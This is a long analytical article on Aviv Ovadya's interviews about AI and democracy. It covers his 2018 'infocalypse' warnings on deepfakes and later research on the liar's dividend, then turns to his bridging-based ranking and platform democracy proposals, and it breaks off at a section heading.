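# Aviv Ovadya's interviews and podcast appearances on AI and democracy, 2018–2024

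## Who is Aviv Ovadya, and which interviews make up the record?

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist who works on how social media and artificial intelligence affect a society's ability to inform and govern itself. He runs the AI & Democracy Foundation, a California nonprofit. He first drew wide attention in February 2018, when BuzzFeed News presented him as the man who had predicted the fake-news crisis of 2016 and now expected an "infocalypse", his word for a catastrophic failure of a society's ability to tell what is true. By 2023 journalists were asking him how companies should test AI, who should regulate it, and whether ordinary citizens could have a say. He gave at least fifteen interviews and comments to the press between the BuzzFeed profile and January 2024.

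### Career

Most of what is public about Ovadya's career comes from short biographies, nearly all titled *Aviv Ovadya*, on the websites of organisations he has worked with. Ovadya probably supplied the text, since the biographies agree closely, down to some of the phrasing. That is normal for such pages, and there is no reason to doubt the degrees and posts they list, but biographies with a single origin don't independently confirm each other.

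Ovadya earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at MIT. According to the Belfer Center, he then worked in Silicon Valley on engineering and products, and spent brief periods in Vietnam and Brazil. The biography accompanying his paper *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022) lists his early jobs in San Francisco as software engineer, product designer and product manager. So he came to the subject from the technology industry, which he would later criticise, rather than from journalism or political science.

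In the 2018 BuzzFeed profile *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis*, Charlie Warzel writes that Ovadya abandoned his work in mid-2016 to warn people about misinformation. A few weeks before the US presidential election, Ovadya gave technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area a presentation called "Infocalypse". He gives the same account in a 2018 essay, *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, where he calls himself "one of the few raising the alarm". The University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, which employed him, uses almost the same words. Metro US, in *The man who predicted the fake news crisis says something much worse*, describes a "crusade" to alert tech companies, but Metro was retelling the BuzzFeed interview. The warning seems well enough attested, but how unusual it was in 2016 is harder to establish, because the claim that few others gave it comes from Ovadya,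 a former employer and a journalist who had interviewed him.

In 2018 Ovadya was both a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism and the first chief technologist at the Michigan center. At Michigan he led development of the Iffy Quotient, a measure of how much of the most popular material on Facebook and Twitter came from unreliable sites. He then founded the Thoughtful Technology Project, which the Columbia Journalism Review described as a San Francisco nonprofit "launching soon". He also consulted for the fact-checking site Snopes; Meedan, a nonprofit that builds fact-checking software; and the Partnership on AI, which brings AI companies together with civil society groups.

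Ovadya was a fellow in the Technology and Public Purpose Project at Harvard's Belfer Center for 2021–22. There he developed "platform democracy", a proposal that technology companies hand contested policy decisions to assemblies of the people affected. He has since been an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and a visiting researcher at Cambridge University.

The AI & Democracy Foundation took shape over 2023 and 2024. The Journal of Democracy called Ovadya "a founder" of it in October 2023, while an undated DemocracyNext biography describes it as "soon to be launched". The Org, a company staff directory and a weaker source than the others, dates his start as chief executive to March 2024. According to the foundation's *About* page, "AI & Democracy Foundation" is the operating name of Thoughtful Tech Project Inc., so legally it appears to be the earlier nonprofit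 under a new name.

Ovadya's outside work matters for reading his later interviews. DemocracyNext says he has advised efforts at Meta, Twitter and OpenAI, "formally or informally", and the Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that he helped Meta and OpenAI try the methods his foundation promotes. The Knight First Amendment Institute lists Cohere, which builds language models, among his clients. He therefore knows more than most commentators about how these companies make decisions, but he also has a professional stake in his foundation's methods and in the companies' willingness to try them.

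### Three terms

*Synthetic media* means video, audio, images or text that AI has made or altered. The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real person doing or saying something they never did. Samantha Cole, the journalist who broke the deepfakes story, explained the method used at the time in *The Reality-Distorting Tools Of The Future* (2018), a segment of the American radio programme Science Friday. The user gave an algorithm hundreds of pictures of one person's face and a video of somebody else. Hours or days later, the algorithm produced a video in which the first person seemed to appear. The term excludes real footage that someone has misleadingly cut by hand. Ovadya's Belfer Center biography lists both deepfakes and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as examples of synthetic media, so his interviews on fake video and on chatbots are more closely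 related than they may seem.

*Engagement-based ranking* is a way of ordering a social media feed. A platform has far more posts than any user can read, so software has to choose which come first, and under this method the choice depends on how likely each post is to draw clicks, shares and comments. In a simple version the software estimates the probability (P) of each reaction, multiplies it by a weight (w) that the company has set, and adds up the results:

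score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(share) + w₃ × P(comment)

Suppose a company gives a click a weight of 1, a share a weight of 10, and ignores comments. A careful news report with a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An insulting post with an 8% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a share scores 0.08 + 0.40 = 0.48, so it ranks first even though fewer people would click on it. The score doesn't measure whether either one is true. Ovadya hosted an event at Harvard, the Belfer Center's *Recommendations and Democracy*, which started from the stronger claim that the current design "rewards the people who seek to divide us". That claim is about the design's effects and needs separate evidence.

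*Deliberative democracy* means making public decisions through informed discussion among citizens, and not only through votes or polls. Unlike a poll, which collects the opinions people already have, a deliberative process gives people evidence and time before asking for their view. The usual form is the citizens' assembly. Organisers choose the members by lottery (sortition), normally adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the question in small groups, and then agree on recommendations. Whether these are binding depends on the body that convened the assembly. The AI & Democracy Foundation presents such assemblies as a "complement to our existing democratic systems".

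### The appearances

The Berkman Klein Center's dated list of its affiliates' publications and press coverage includes Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, and all the 2023 and 2024 appearances below. The earlier dates come mostly from the outlets. Art of the Prank's *Aviv Ovadya and the Coming "Infocalypse"* dates the BuzzFeed profile to 11 February 2018, and Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2018) listed the profile a day later. Rationally Speaking, a podcast about reasoning and evidence, interviewed Ovadya in September 2018 for episode 217, *The problem of false, biased, and artificial news*. An interview in the Brunswick Review, a business magazine, has no clear date but belongs with the coverage that followed the BuzzFeed profile.

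The list has fewer entries after this point. An undated page for an MIT Technology Review event lists Ovadya as founder of the Thoughtful Technology Project but contains only a biography. The next substantial text is *EA Philly's Infodemics Event Part 2*, from a January 2021 event of the Philadelphia branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Three podcasts on his governance proposals followed: Justin Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2021), for the site Tech Policy Press; Techdirt's *What Is Platform Democracy?*, which the podcast app Metacast dates to 31 May 2022; and Gavan Wilhite's *Platforms for the People* (2022), on REROUTE.FM. For the Hard Fork episode *Can ChatGPT Make This Podcast?* (2022), the record consists of The New York Times' episode notes and a quotation that the magazine HOLO published the same day.

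| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Feb 2018 | BuzzFeed News, Charlie Warzel | The "infocalypse" | Quotations in a long profile |
| 16 Feb 2018 | Science Friday, Ira Flatow | Deepfakes and forged audio | Full transcript with speaker labels; edited highlights |
| 16 Sep 2018 | Rationally Speaking, Julia Galef | False, biased and artificial news | Full episode; the show posts many of its transcripts |
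| Undated, probably 2018–19 | Brunswick Review | What businesses can do about deepfakes | Written-up interview |
| 14 Jan 2021 | Effective Altruism Philadelphia, the event's organiser | Information disorder as a cause to work on | Transcript of a talk and an interview |
| 21 Nov 2021 | Tech Policy Press, Justin Hendrix | Platform democracy | Audio and show notes |
| 31 May 2022 | Techdirt Podcast | Platform democracy | Audio (52 minutes) and show notes |
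| 1 Aug 2022 | REROUTE.FM, Gavan Wilhite | Government by lottery, company incentives, better algorithms | Audio (75 minutes) and show notes |
| 9 Dec 2022 | Hard Fork, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton | ChatGPT and who should govern it | Audio (58 minutes), episode notes, a published quotation |
| 11 Jan 2023 | The Washington Post | Less polarising feed algorithms | Comments in an article |
| 17 Feb 2023 | TechCrunch | Citizens' control of AI | Quotations in an article |
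| 29 Mar 2023 | Marketplace | Testing of GPT-4 | Short interview |
| 31 Mar 2023 | The New York Times | International regulation of AI | Comment in an article |
| 27 Jul 2023 | The New York Times | Holes in chatbots' safety controls | Comment in an article |
| 22 Jan 2024 | The Washington Post | AI in the 2024 elections | Comments in an article |

The Berkman Klein list also includes pieces Ovadya wrote himself, such as a July 2023 WIRED article on Meta and an October 2023 essay in the Journal of Democracy. They do not count as interviews here because he could polish his arguments without interruption.

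### How far to trust each kind of source

The long conversations are the most useful because a host with an hour has time to object, and Ovadya then has to answer, concede or change the subject. Hendrix also brought in two researchers, Renée DiResta and Joe Bak-Coleman, to help evaluate the proposal. Show notes are a poor substitute for the audio because they give the date, guests and topics but almost nothing of what Ovadya said.

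Even a good transcript can contain errors. Science Friday's labels every speaker, but the programme warns that a contractor made it "on a tight deadline" and that its fidelity to the audio may vary. The transcript twice has Flatow introducing Ovadya as chief technologist for "social area of responsibility", a garbled version of the Michigan center's name, which appears correctly in the guest list on the same page. One of Ovadya's answers is missing a word that the transcriber could not hear, probably "audio", which he had been discussing a few minutes earlier. The transcript also has Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher on the panel, contrasting video of a real person with video "generated from an organism", but Lyu must have said "algorithm". Readers can correct that error without the recording, but they would probably miss one that made sense.

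Science Friday also published edited highlights, in which Ovadya says that a society unable to believe anything is "sort of what a failed state looks like". The full transcript omits "sort of". An editor who is shortening a text has little reason to add a hedge, so the transcriber probably removed it, which would make the highlights more faithful here. But the highlights are misleading where they skip from this remark to Ovadya's caution that the decline will not be so sudden, as if he were correcting himself. In the transcript, the caution is his answer to Flatow, who has just asked how much time is left before democracy fails. Nine days after the broadcast, PRI (2018) published an article drawn from the same conversation, and its editors added the words "question of" in brackets to repair one of his sentences.

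Machine-made transcripts, which many podcast apps now offer, are riskier. They often leave out the speakers' names, so when a host argues back, a reader can easily attribute the host's objection to Ovadya. Quotations from these transcripts need checking against the recording, or at least against the surrounding exchange.

Ovadya told his Philadelphia audience that he was not directly affiliated with effective altruism but would use "a little bit of that language". Some of the vocabulary in the transcript is therefore borrowed for the occasion and shouldn't be given too much weight.

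News articles quote Ovadya selectively. A reporter may talk to him for half an hour and print two sentences, usually without the question that prompted them, and readers can mistake the reporter's own words for his. Equality by Lot's *Ovadya* (2023), a post on a blog about sortition, reproduces part of the TechCrunch article, including a passage that begins "That means you; it means me". The reporter wrote that passage, though it reads like a campaigner's speech. Nieman Lab recommended the BuzzFeed profile with three sentences. The first two quote Ovadya, but the third, about "slick, easy-to-use" tools for falsifying reality, is Warzel's paraphrase. The name of the danger also changed as other outlets picked it up. Ovadya called his talk "Infocalypse" and wrote "infopocalypse" in his essay. The BuzzFeed headline used "Information Apocalypse", and within a week Science Friday was attributing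 that phrase to Ovadya.

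## What did he warn of in 2018, and how did interviewers test the warning?

Ovadya's 2018 warning was a chain of claims, though he never set it out formally. Social media platforms reward sensational material whether or not it is true. AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce, which gives the platforms more false material to reward. Once everybody knows fakes exist, a person caught on a real recording can call it fake. When checking becomes too much work, people stop trying to judge what is true. The end point is the infocalypse, which he described in his essay that spring as the failure of "the marketplace of ideas", the notion that true beliefs win out if all beliefs can compete openly.

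### The argument

The claim about platforms described conditions that already existed. In 2016, Ovadya used an off-the-shelf analytics tool and found that a significant share of the most popular news on online platforms was inaccurate or misleading. In the essay, he argued that attention and money went to whoever was sensational or divisive, whether that was a Russian troll, a monk in Myanmar preaching ethnic cleansing or an established newspaper. The 2016 finding doesn't show that the platforms' ranking made inaccurate or misleading stories popular, since people might have sought them out anyway.

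In 2018 Ovadya added a warning that forgery was becoming easier. Teams at Stanford and the University of Washington had already altered broadcast footage so that world leaders appeared to say things they never said. Faking a voice or a conversation had previously taken a skilled person, Ovadya told Warzel, but soon anyone would be able to do it by pressing a button. He described several uses for such tools. In "diplomacy manipulation", somebody forges a clip of a leader declaring war, and people only have to believe it long enough to provoke a reckless response. In "polity simulation", bots flood legislators with pleas from invented constituents. Warzel pointed to a crude precedent from 2017, when more than a million fake accounts filled a US regulator's public consultation on internet rules. In "automated laser phishing", software reads a person's public posts and writes messages that seem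 to come from their friends. Ovadya also imagined a black market in manipulable people, or "human puppets", but called that idea far-fetched.

In the BuzzFeed profile, the point about deniability comes from Renée DiResta, a researcher of computational propaganda, not Ovadya. She told Warzel that the technology can do damage even if nobody makes a fake video, because its existence is enough to cast doubt on real ones. Her example was Donald Trump, who had begun to deny that the voice on the *Access Hollywood* tape was his. Later writers have often conflated DiResta's remarks with Ovadya's. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this kind of deniability the "liar's dividend" in 2019.

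Ovadya coined the term "reality apathy" and explained it with the example of email. If every piece of spam looked exactly like an email from a friend, people would end up ignoring their email. He feared that they would do the same with the news, and that voters would then know too little for democracy to work. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because a newspaper reader can still check who published a story, while a person whose inbox is full of perfect imitations can't tell which emails are real. Ovadya had a partial answer. He said this kind of apathy is already common in places where information is poor, and that its spread to rich democracies would be new.

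It is unclear how confident Ovadya was. "We are so screwed it's beyond what most of us can imagine", he told Warzel, and he defended alarmism as useful. But he also said that he wanted people to take the possibility seriously and that recent months had been "really promising". Warzel describes the projection as covering two decades, which takes it to about 2038. When Warzel asked what warning signs he was watching for, Ovadya paused and said he wasn't sure, since many had already happened. His forecast is difficult to prove wrong because it lacks a probability or a list of signs.

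As remedies, Ovadya proposes in the essay continuous monitoring of how much popular news is false, and review boards for AI research modelled on those that vet medical studies. He also proposes "authenticity infrastructure", meaning technology that certifies when and where a camera recorded a video, and changes to what platforms reward, perhaps with a fund to pay people who catch forgeries. He doubted that labelling a video as forged would be enough, because a label may not change what viewers believe.

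### The early objections

Ovadya told the Brunswick Review that the most common response in 2016 was "Prove to me that it's a problem." People said that propaganda had always existed. He replied that one could say the same of nuclear weapons, since a spear also kills, but nuclear weapons changed the scale of killing so much that diplomacy had to change. The comparison shows how an old danger can become much worse, but it assumes that fakes will have a very large effect, which is what the sceptics wanted him to prove. He was already relying on it to ask for far more money than the single-digit millions of dollars that some organisations had invested. He wanted tens of millions from each of many organisations and billions overall.

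On Science Friday, a few days after the BuzzFeed profile, Ovadya gave an example that other coverage kept repeating. In it, a fake recording in which Trump seems to be overheard ordering a missile attack on North Korea might lead North Korea to launch a real missile in response. The host, Ira Flatow, asked for the worst case so far. Ovadya said that no forged video or audio had yet deeply affected diplomacy. He instead described an incident he only half remembered, in which a Pakistani official had responded to a false news story by making threats about nuclear weapons. He meant that a convincing video would be worse. But the story was plain text, so the incident is also evidence that a dangerous hoax doesn't need AI, and it ended without a war.

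Flatow's staff had tried to put his face on Humphrey Bogart's in *Casablanca*, and he said the result "was not pretty". Samantha Cole agreed that making a deepfake still took patience and a powerful graphics processor. So the button Ovadya had described to Warzel was still a prediction in February 2018.

Siwei Lyu, the forensics researcher on the panel, was working on a way to detect fake videos by looking for a pulse. Each heartbeat pushes blood through the skin and slightly changes its colour. Software can amplify that change in a video of a real person, and the signal should be much weaker in a generated face. Ovadya objected that a forger with access to any such detector can run each fake through it, keep whatever gets past, and train the generating system to produce more like that. He called this "a cat and mouse game" and not a long-term solution. He still recommended spending on detection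 for the time being, which is consistent with the essay's view of detection as a stopgap until cameras can certify their own footage.

Flatow also asked why anyone researches these tools. Cole mentioned film-making and hiding the identity of people who need protection, and Lyu mentioned scientific curiosity. A caller, John from Maryland, compared this curiosity to a child "playing with matches and gasoline". Ovadya granted some truth in that but didn't propose stopping the research. He wanted the equivalent of 10% of the money going into AI to be spent on reducing its harms, through organisations that would study its effects on elections and courts. He had told Warzel that he came from "the free and open source culture" and didn't aim to stop technology, which probably explains why he proposed funding rather than a ban. He gave no reason for choosing 10%. He also didn't say when the failed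 democracy that Flatow asked about might come, only that things would get worse "fairly rapidly".

### Julia Galef's questions

Galef pressed Ovadya harder than any other interviewer did in 2018, in a 38-minute episode of Rationally Speaking, *Aviv Ovadya on "The problem of false, biased, and artificial news"*. They distinguished three things that people lump together as "fake news". A story can be false, as when somebody invents an event; biased, as when a writer picks true facts to give a misleading picture; or artificial, as with a deepfake.

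The distinction has held up well, partly because one category can apply without the other, which Ovadya's missile example obscures. The leading case in The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* is an advertisement by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee that shows an AI-altered James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reciting social media posts. Talarico never filmed the video, but he had written the posts years earlier, and the words "AI-generated" appear on screen. Although the video is artificial and the selection of posts is hostile, a fact-checker who looked for the posts would find them.

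Galef asked whether verification would keep pace with forgery. Ovadya replied that attackers often win. Later evidence on detection supports him. The Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves, according to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). In Brazil, the fact-checkers at Agência Lupa and the college FAAP found at least 40 viral political fakes between February and June 2026. Detection tools frequently missed them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). Most participants in a study that Amacher (2026) describes could not reliably tell deepfakes from real media unaided.

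But a fake that nobody can detect may still fail to convince. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions to a forged recording of Sudan's army chief apparently discussing an attack on civilians. Of the 106 most-liked comments under the post that spread it, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust. About a tenth of the reasons Mohamed coded for the distrust concerned AI, while 37% concerned the person who posted the recording. These commenters judged the recording by reputation and political loyalty. This crude method would reject an unwelcome truth just as easily, and popular comments are not a fair sample of everyone who listened. Still, Ovadya's reply covers the contest between forger and detector and leaves out the other ways people decide what to believe.

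Galef also asked whether outright falsehoods matter less than bias. There is a good case that they do, since a partisan outlet can mislead its audience every day without printing anything false. Ovadya's favoured tool in the conversation was credibility ratings for news sources, which he called "core infrastructure" that platforms, advertisers and readers would all build on. Ratings work well for falsehood, because a rater can count how often an outlet publishes invented stories and check whether it corrects them. Bias is much harder to rate, because two honest raters may agree on every fact in an article and disagree about whether it left out something important. The ratings might well be worth having, but they don't show that falsehood is the bigger problem, and they would do least about bias, which Galef suspected was worse.

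Ovadya conceded that causality is hard to prove when measuring the harm. A voter who sees a false story and then votes for the candidate it favours may have intended to all along, and no one can rerun the election without the story. This is a fair reply to anyone who takes missing proof as evidence of safety, but it also weakens his own position, since the same difficulty prevents him from showing that the harm is large. It is also hard to reconcile with what he told the Brunswick Review about there being "a lot of evidence". The monitoring he was building at Michigan could measure how much unreliable material people were sharing, but not how it affected them. Experiments can measure the effect of one fake on one person, and political scientists have since run many.

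Galef's last challenge was to ask why Ovadya treated misinformation as a threat to civilisation, when plenty of other things are bad for democracy. Ovadya answered that misinformation raises the risk of catastrophe by weakening cooperation. On this view, even a false story that kills no one directly can leave a society less able to agree on what is happening, and therefore less able to act together when something dangerous comes along. This is a better argument than the missile scenario because it doesn't depend on a single perfect hoax. It explains how the stakes could be very high, but not how high they are. Estimating that would require knowing how much misinformation reduces cooperation and how much the loss of cooperation adds to the risk of disaster, and Ovadya had just said that even the first kind of effect is hard to establish.

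### What has happened since

Ovadya was right that fakes would become cheap and common. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that American campaigns spent that amount before the 2026 midterm elections, after spending almost nothing in the previous cycle. More than 70% of the videos carried no notice that they used AI. Two weeks earlier, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) gave a total of $80 million. Not all of these advertisements are deepfakes, and the buyers are campaigns and parties, not the anonymous bad actors of the 2018 scenarios. But bad actors have used AI too. Ahmed notes that in October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in real outlets. This resembles "polity simulation",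 but with editors as the targets instead of legislators.

It is much less clear whether the fakes work. Critics of the alarm over deepfakes can point to strong early evidence from autumn 2020, when researchers ran two survey experiments with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that deepfakes fooled people about as often as other fake news did, and damaged the target about as much as an ordinary attack advertisement. Respondents mostly doubted scandals that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. The 2024 election was consistent with these findings. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the main false stories of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to hurricanes.

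More recent experiments are more worrying. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. The videos substantially harmed politicians' reputations and text-only fakes did not, though journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm. A study covered by Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, found that fact-checks don't repair all the damage. Better technology may explain part of the difference from 2020, but the studies also measure different things. A viewer can correctly suspect that a video is fake and still think less of the person in it, so Ovadya's focus on telling true from false may miss some of the harm, although his doubt about labels looks well founded.

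Neither set of experiments shows that deepfakes swing elections. After the midterms, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, had won the Texas Senate seat. His win shows that such ads aren't decisive on their own, but they may still have had a small effect, since he might have won by more without them.

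DiResta's point about deniability has had the most careful testing. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the report misinformation, either saying that nobody can know what is true these days or blaming opponents. The lie worked against written reports, raising support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations with the first strategy and 0.21 with the second. In one of the experiments, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. The lie mostly failed against video, raising support in only one of four comparisons. This is nearly the opposite of what one would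 expect from the 2018 warnings, since deepfakes were supposed to discredit video.

However, Schiff and colleagues collected the video results in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used an AI image or video generator. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024 with 182 German participants, most of them students. Each participant watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read an apology, and half read a false statement that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored between 4.1 and 4.4 when they falsely claimed the video was a deepfake and about 3.0 when they apologised.

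The gap is big, but it probably overstates the benefit of lying. Schiff and colleagues' video experiments compared the lie with silence, whereas this one compared it with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk. Some of the difference must come from the harm done by confessing. The mediation analysis by Grohmann and colleagues supports this, as only about a sixth of the effect ran through participants' belief that the video was manipulated. The lie did create doubt, though. For one of the two politicians, it moved the average viewer from leaning towards "genuine" to almost exactly "undecided".

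The tactic has had mixed results outside the laboratory. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, falsely claimed that a leaked recording of him was made by AI. Mohamed found that 91.4% of the 105 most-liked replies expressed distrust of him and 1.9% expressed belief. Many people replying pointed out that the recording had inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices that AI could not yet produce, an argument that weakens as AI models improve. Doubt can also spread without a liar encouraging it. In March 2026, during the war in Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a "proof of life" video while AI was making people unsure what was real, according to a New York Times report listed in *Liar's dividend* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

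The evidence for reality apathy is thin. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts quoted before the midterms worried that voters would start to doubt real material, but this repeats Ovadya's prediction without testing it. Schiff and colleagues expected false claims that something was fake to reduce trust in the media and found no such effect, though only 23% to 33% of their control groups trusted the media. Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect either. Their participants who took the real video for a fake trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but the distrust may have come first. All these experiments measured people's responses within minutes of a single false claim, while Ovadya described exhaustion that builds up over years. Testing that would mean following the same people long enough to see whether they stop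 checking.

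## How did he move from false information to new democratic institutions?

By January 2021, when he spoke to Effective Altruism Philadelphia, Ovadya had shifted his focus from fakes to "epistemic competence", by which he meant the desire and capacity of people, organisations and governments "to effectively make sense of the world". False information damages this competence, but so do true information used to bully people and accurate news that leaves out whole issues.

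He told the audience that most people worried about how much false material existed, but that what people pay attention to often matters more. A platform could delete half its false stories and still send just as many readers to the rest. The credibility ratings he had recommended to Julia Galef in 2018 grade the quality of sources, but attention depends on how platforms rank posts, and therefore on who controls the ranking.

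Ovadya concluded that ordinary people will fail to work out whom to trust, and that only "really powerful and wealthy entities" can fight back against deceivers. Some deceivers are states or corporations with enormous resources, and they have more "moral freedom of movement" than honest people because they will do whatever works, including co-opting institutions. The entities that fight back need strong checks and balances, because power and wealth bring bad incentives of their own.

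This argument moves too quickly from individuals to powerful institutions. People seldom judge alone, and Sudanese commenters dismissed a forged recording because of who had posted it, without help from a powerful institution. Another problem is that deceivers who can co-opt existing institutions can presumably co-opt a new one, so a great deal depends on the checks placed on it. Ovadya said that the governance of platforms was "terrible" and that national governments could be co-opted too. He added that elections "don't work, in many contexts", but that other democratic structures could decide platform policy, and that companies might welcome them because some decisions bring bad publicity whichever way they go. He had been privately circulating a two-page version of this idea since early autumn 2020.

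The organiser, Quinn, then interviewed him using effective altruism's usual tests for a cause: importance, tractability (how much effort would help) and neglectedness (how little others are doing). On importance, Quinn called the direct effects "fairly obvious" and asked about the indirect ones. Ovadya said he didn't think "we'll make it through the next 20 years" without addressing the problem, because climate change, mass migration and new technologies will all require global coordination. He had made the same argument about weakened cooperation to Galef, and although he now added a timeframe, he still didn't estimate the size of the effect.

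On tractability, he listed places to intervene, such as recommendation engines, research norms and a prompt that suggests kinder wording before someone sends a hurtful message. The list shows that there is plenty to try, but not that any of it works. On neglectedness, he said the field had grown from roughly a handful of people in early 2016, though he added that this depended on how one counted. He wanted about ten new organisations with specific missions. Asked where people could donate, he said his own organisation couldn't use less than $50,000, because it needed to launch a new project area. Quinn didn't challenge any of these answers, so the interview is a better guide to what Ovadya believed than to how well he could defend it.

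### Bridging-based ranking

In February 2022, Ovadya set out a different way to allocate attention, called bridging-based ranking, in the Belfer Center post *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* He expanded it into a report that May. The method orders a feed by how positively people who usually disagree respond to each item. The software first models the divisions among users, usually from their past behaviour, then looks for posts that get a positive response on both sides of a division.

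For example, in a hypothetical town's online forum with 100 cyclists and 100 drivers, this can change which of two posts ranks first.

| Post (invented) | Cyclists who like it | Drivers who like it | Comments | Total engagement | Approval in the less keen group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drivers are ruining this town" | 80 | 6 | 50 | 136 | 6% |
| "Move the parking and add a bike lane" | 40 | 34 | 6 | 80 | 34% |

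A simple engagement-based system adds up all the reactions, including the drivers' angry comments, and ranks the insult first. A simple bridging system scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less, so it ranks the parking plan first. Ovadya left the exact formula open. The software can rank the posts by who reacted and how, without analyzing their text. This matters because some of the worst harm occurs in countries whose languages the platforms' software handles badly.

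Bridging also differs from showing people more posts from their opponents. Ovadya cites a 2018 experiment by Chris Bail and colleagues suggesting that such exposure can increase polarisation.

Ovadya rejected two popular reforms. He opposed chronological feeds because they reward whoever posts most. Letting users choose their own algorithm appealed to him, but politicians and journalists would still benefit from dividing the people who chose divisive feeds. This repeats the Philadelphia argument that individual choice can't solve a shared problem. The argument depends on ranking having a real effect on division, and Ovadya acknowledges that researchers disagree about how large the effect is.

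#### Who defines the divides?

The town forum also shows why critics worry about the software's model of society: whoever chooses how to divide people can determine which post ranks first. If the software divided the same 200 people by age instead of by transport, and cyclists, drivers and their likes were spread evenly across two age groups of 100, the insult would have 43% approval in both groups and the parking plan 37%, so the insult would return to the top.

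Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, doubted that any metric could do this. He argued that members of a citizens' assembly leave with an opinion they have thought through and can stand behind, while people scrolling through a feed only receive the output of a calculation that may be impossible to explain.

Ovadya replied in the May report that no ranking is neutral. Engagement-based and chronological feeds also favour some people over others, and nobody voted for them. That is true, but it shows only that somebody has to choose a ranking, not who should. He proposed giving the choice to an assembly of the people affected, which makes bridging depend on his proposal for assemblies.

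#### Does it favour bland or majority views?

The Washington Post put this objection to him in January 2023, in an interview that Cape Argus republished as *Social media can be polarising* (2023). Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a technology and rights campaign group, pointed out that slavery and colonisation had "enjoyed overwhelming popular support", while many good ideas, such as LGBTQ rights, were controversial at first. Ovadya agreed that platforms would have to take care not to suppress marginalised views. He said the aim was "productive conflict", not hiding disagreement.

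Greer's point about majorities is only partly right. In the town forum, the insult has more likes than the parking plan and still loses, because a majority made up mostly of one group isn't enough. But a prejudice that every recognised group shares would score very well, particularly if the software doesn't recognise its victims as a group. The point about controversial ideas is harder to answer. A post defending an unpopular minority would score badly for as long as the majority disliked it, which is when the minority needs people to see it. Clyde had made a similar argument, asking whether climate campaigners should soften their news and writing that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward".

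Ovadya took this seriously enough to cite Clyde in the May report. He conceded that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism, and proposed looking for an answer through research into telling constructive conflict from destructive conflict by how users interact. *Bridging Systems* (2023), which he then wrote with a London researcher named Thorburn, includes a finding that one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of political violence. A platform that measured only hostility would have counted the intervention as a success, which shows how difficult the research could be.

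Bail told the Post that much of what bridging promotes is mundane, such as a senator posting about sports or pets. He thought this was valuable because small connections make opponents seem human. That may be so, but a feed full of such posts would not help anyone decide on immigration policy, and Ovadya and Thorburn list shallow content among their open questions.

#### Bridging in use

The best-known working example is Community Notes (formerly Birdwatch), the fact-checking tool on Twitter, now X. Users write notes to correct or explain misleading posts, and other users rate them. The platform publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints have rated it helpful. Meta began adopting a similar system in 2025.

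Ovadya's evidence in 2022 was encouraging but limited. In Twitter's own surveys, most American respondents, including people across the political spectrum, found the published notes at least somewhat helpful. Jennifer Allen and colleagues found in 2021 that the combined ratings of enough Birdwatch users came fairly close to the judgement of professional fact-checkers. Ovadya also cites their finding that a note scored higher when more of its raters shared its author's politics. He presents this as support, but it seems to show that people favour their own side. That is a good reason to require approval from both sides, but it doesn't show that the requirement works.

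Neither result shows that bridging makes a society less divided. Community Notes selects short corrections but doesn't change the order of the feed, so it is a much smaller intervention than the one Ovadya wants. When he wrote the report, he knew of no perfect public example of bridging-based ranking. The closest was a Facebook experiment that apparently ranked comments higher when varied audiences reacted well to them.

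### Platform democracy

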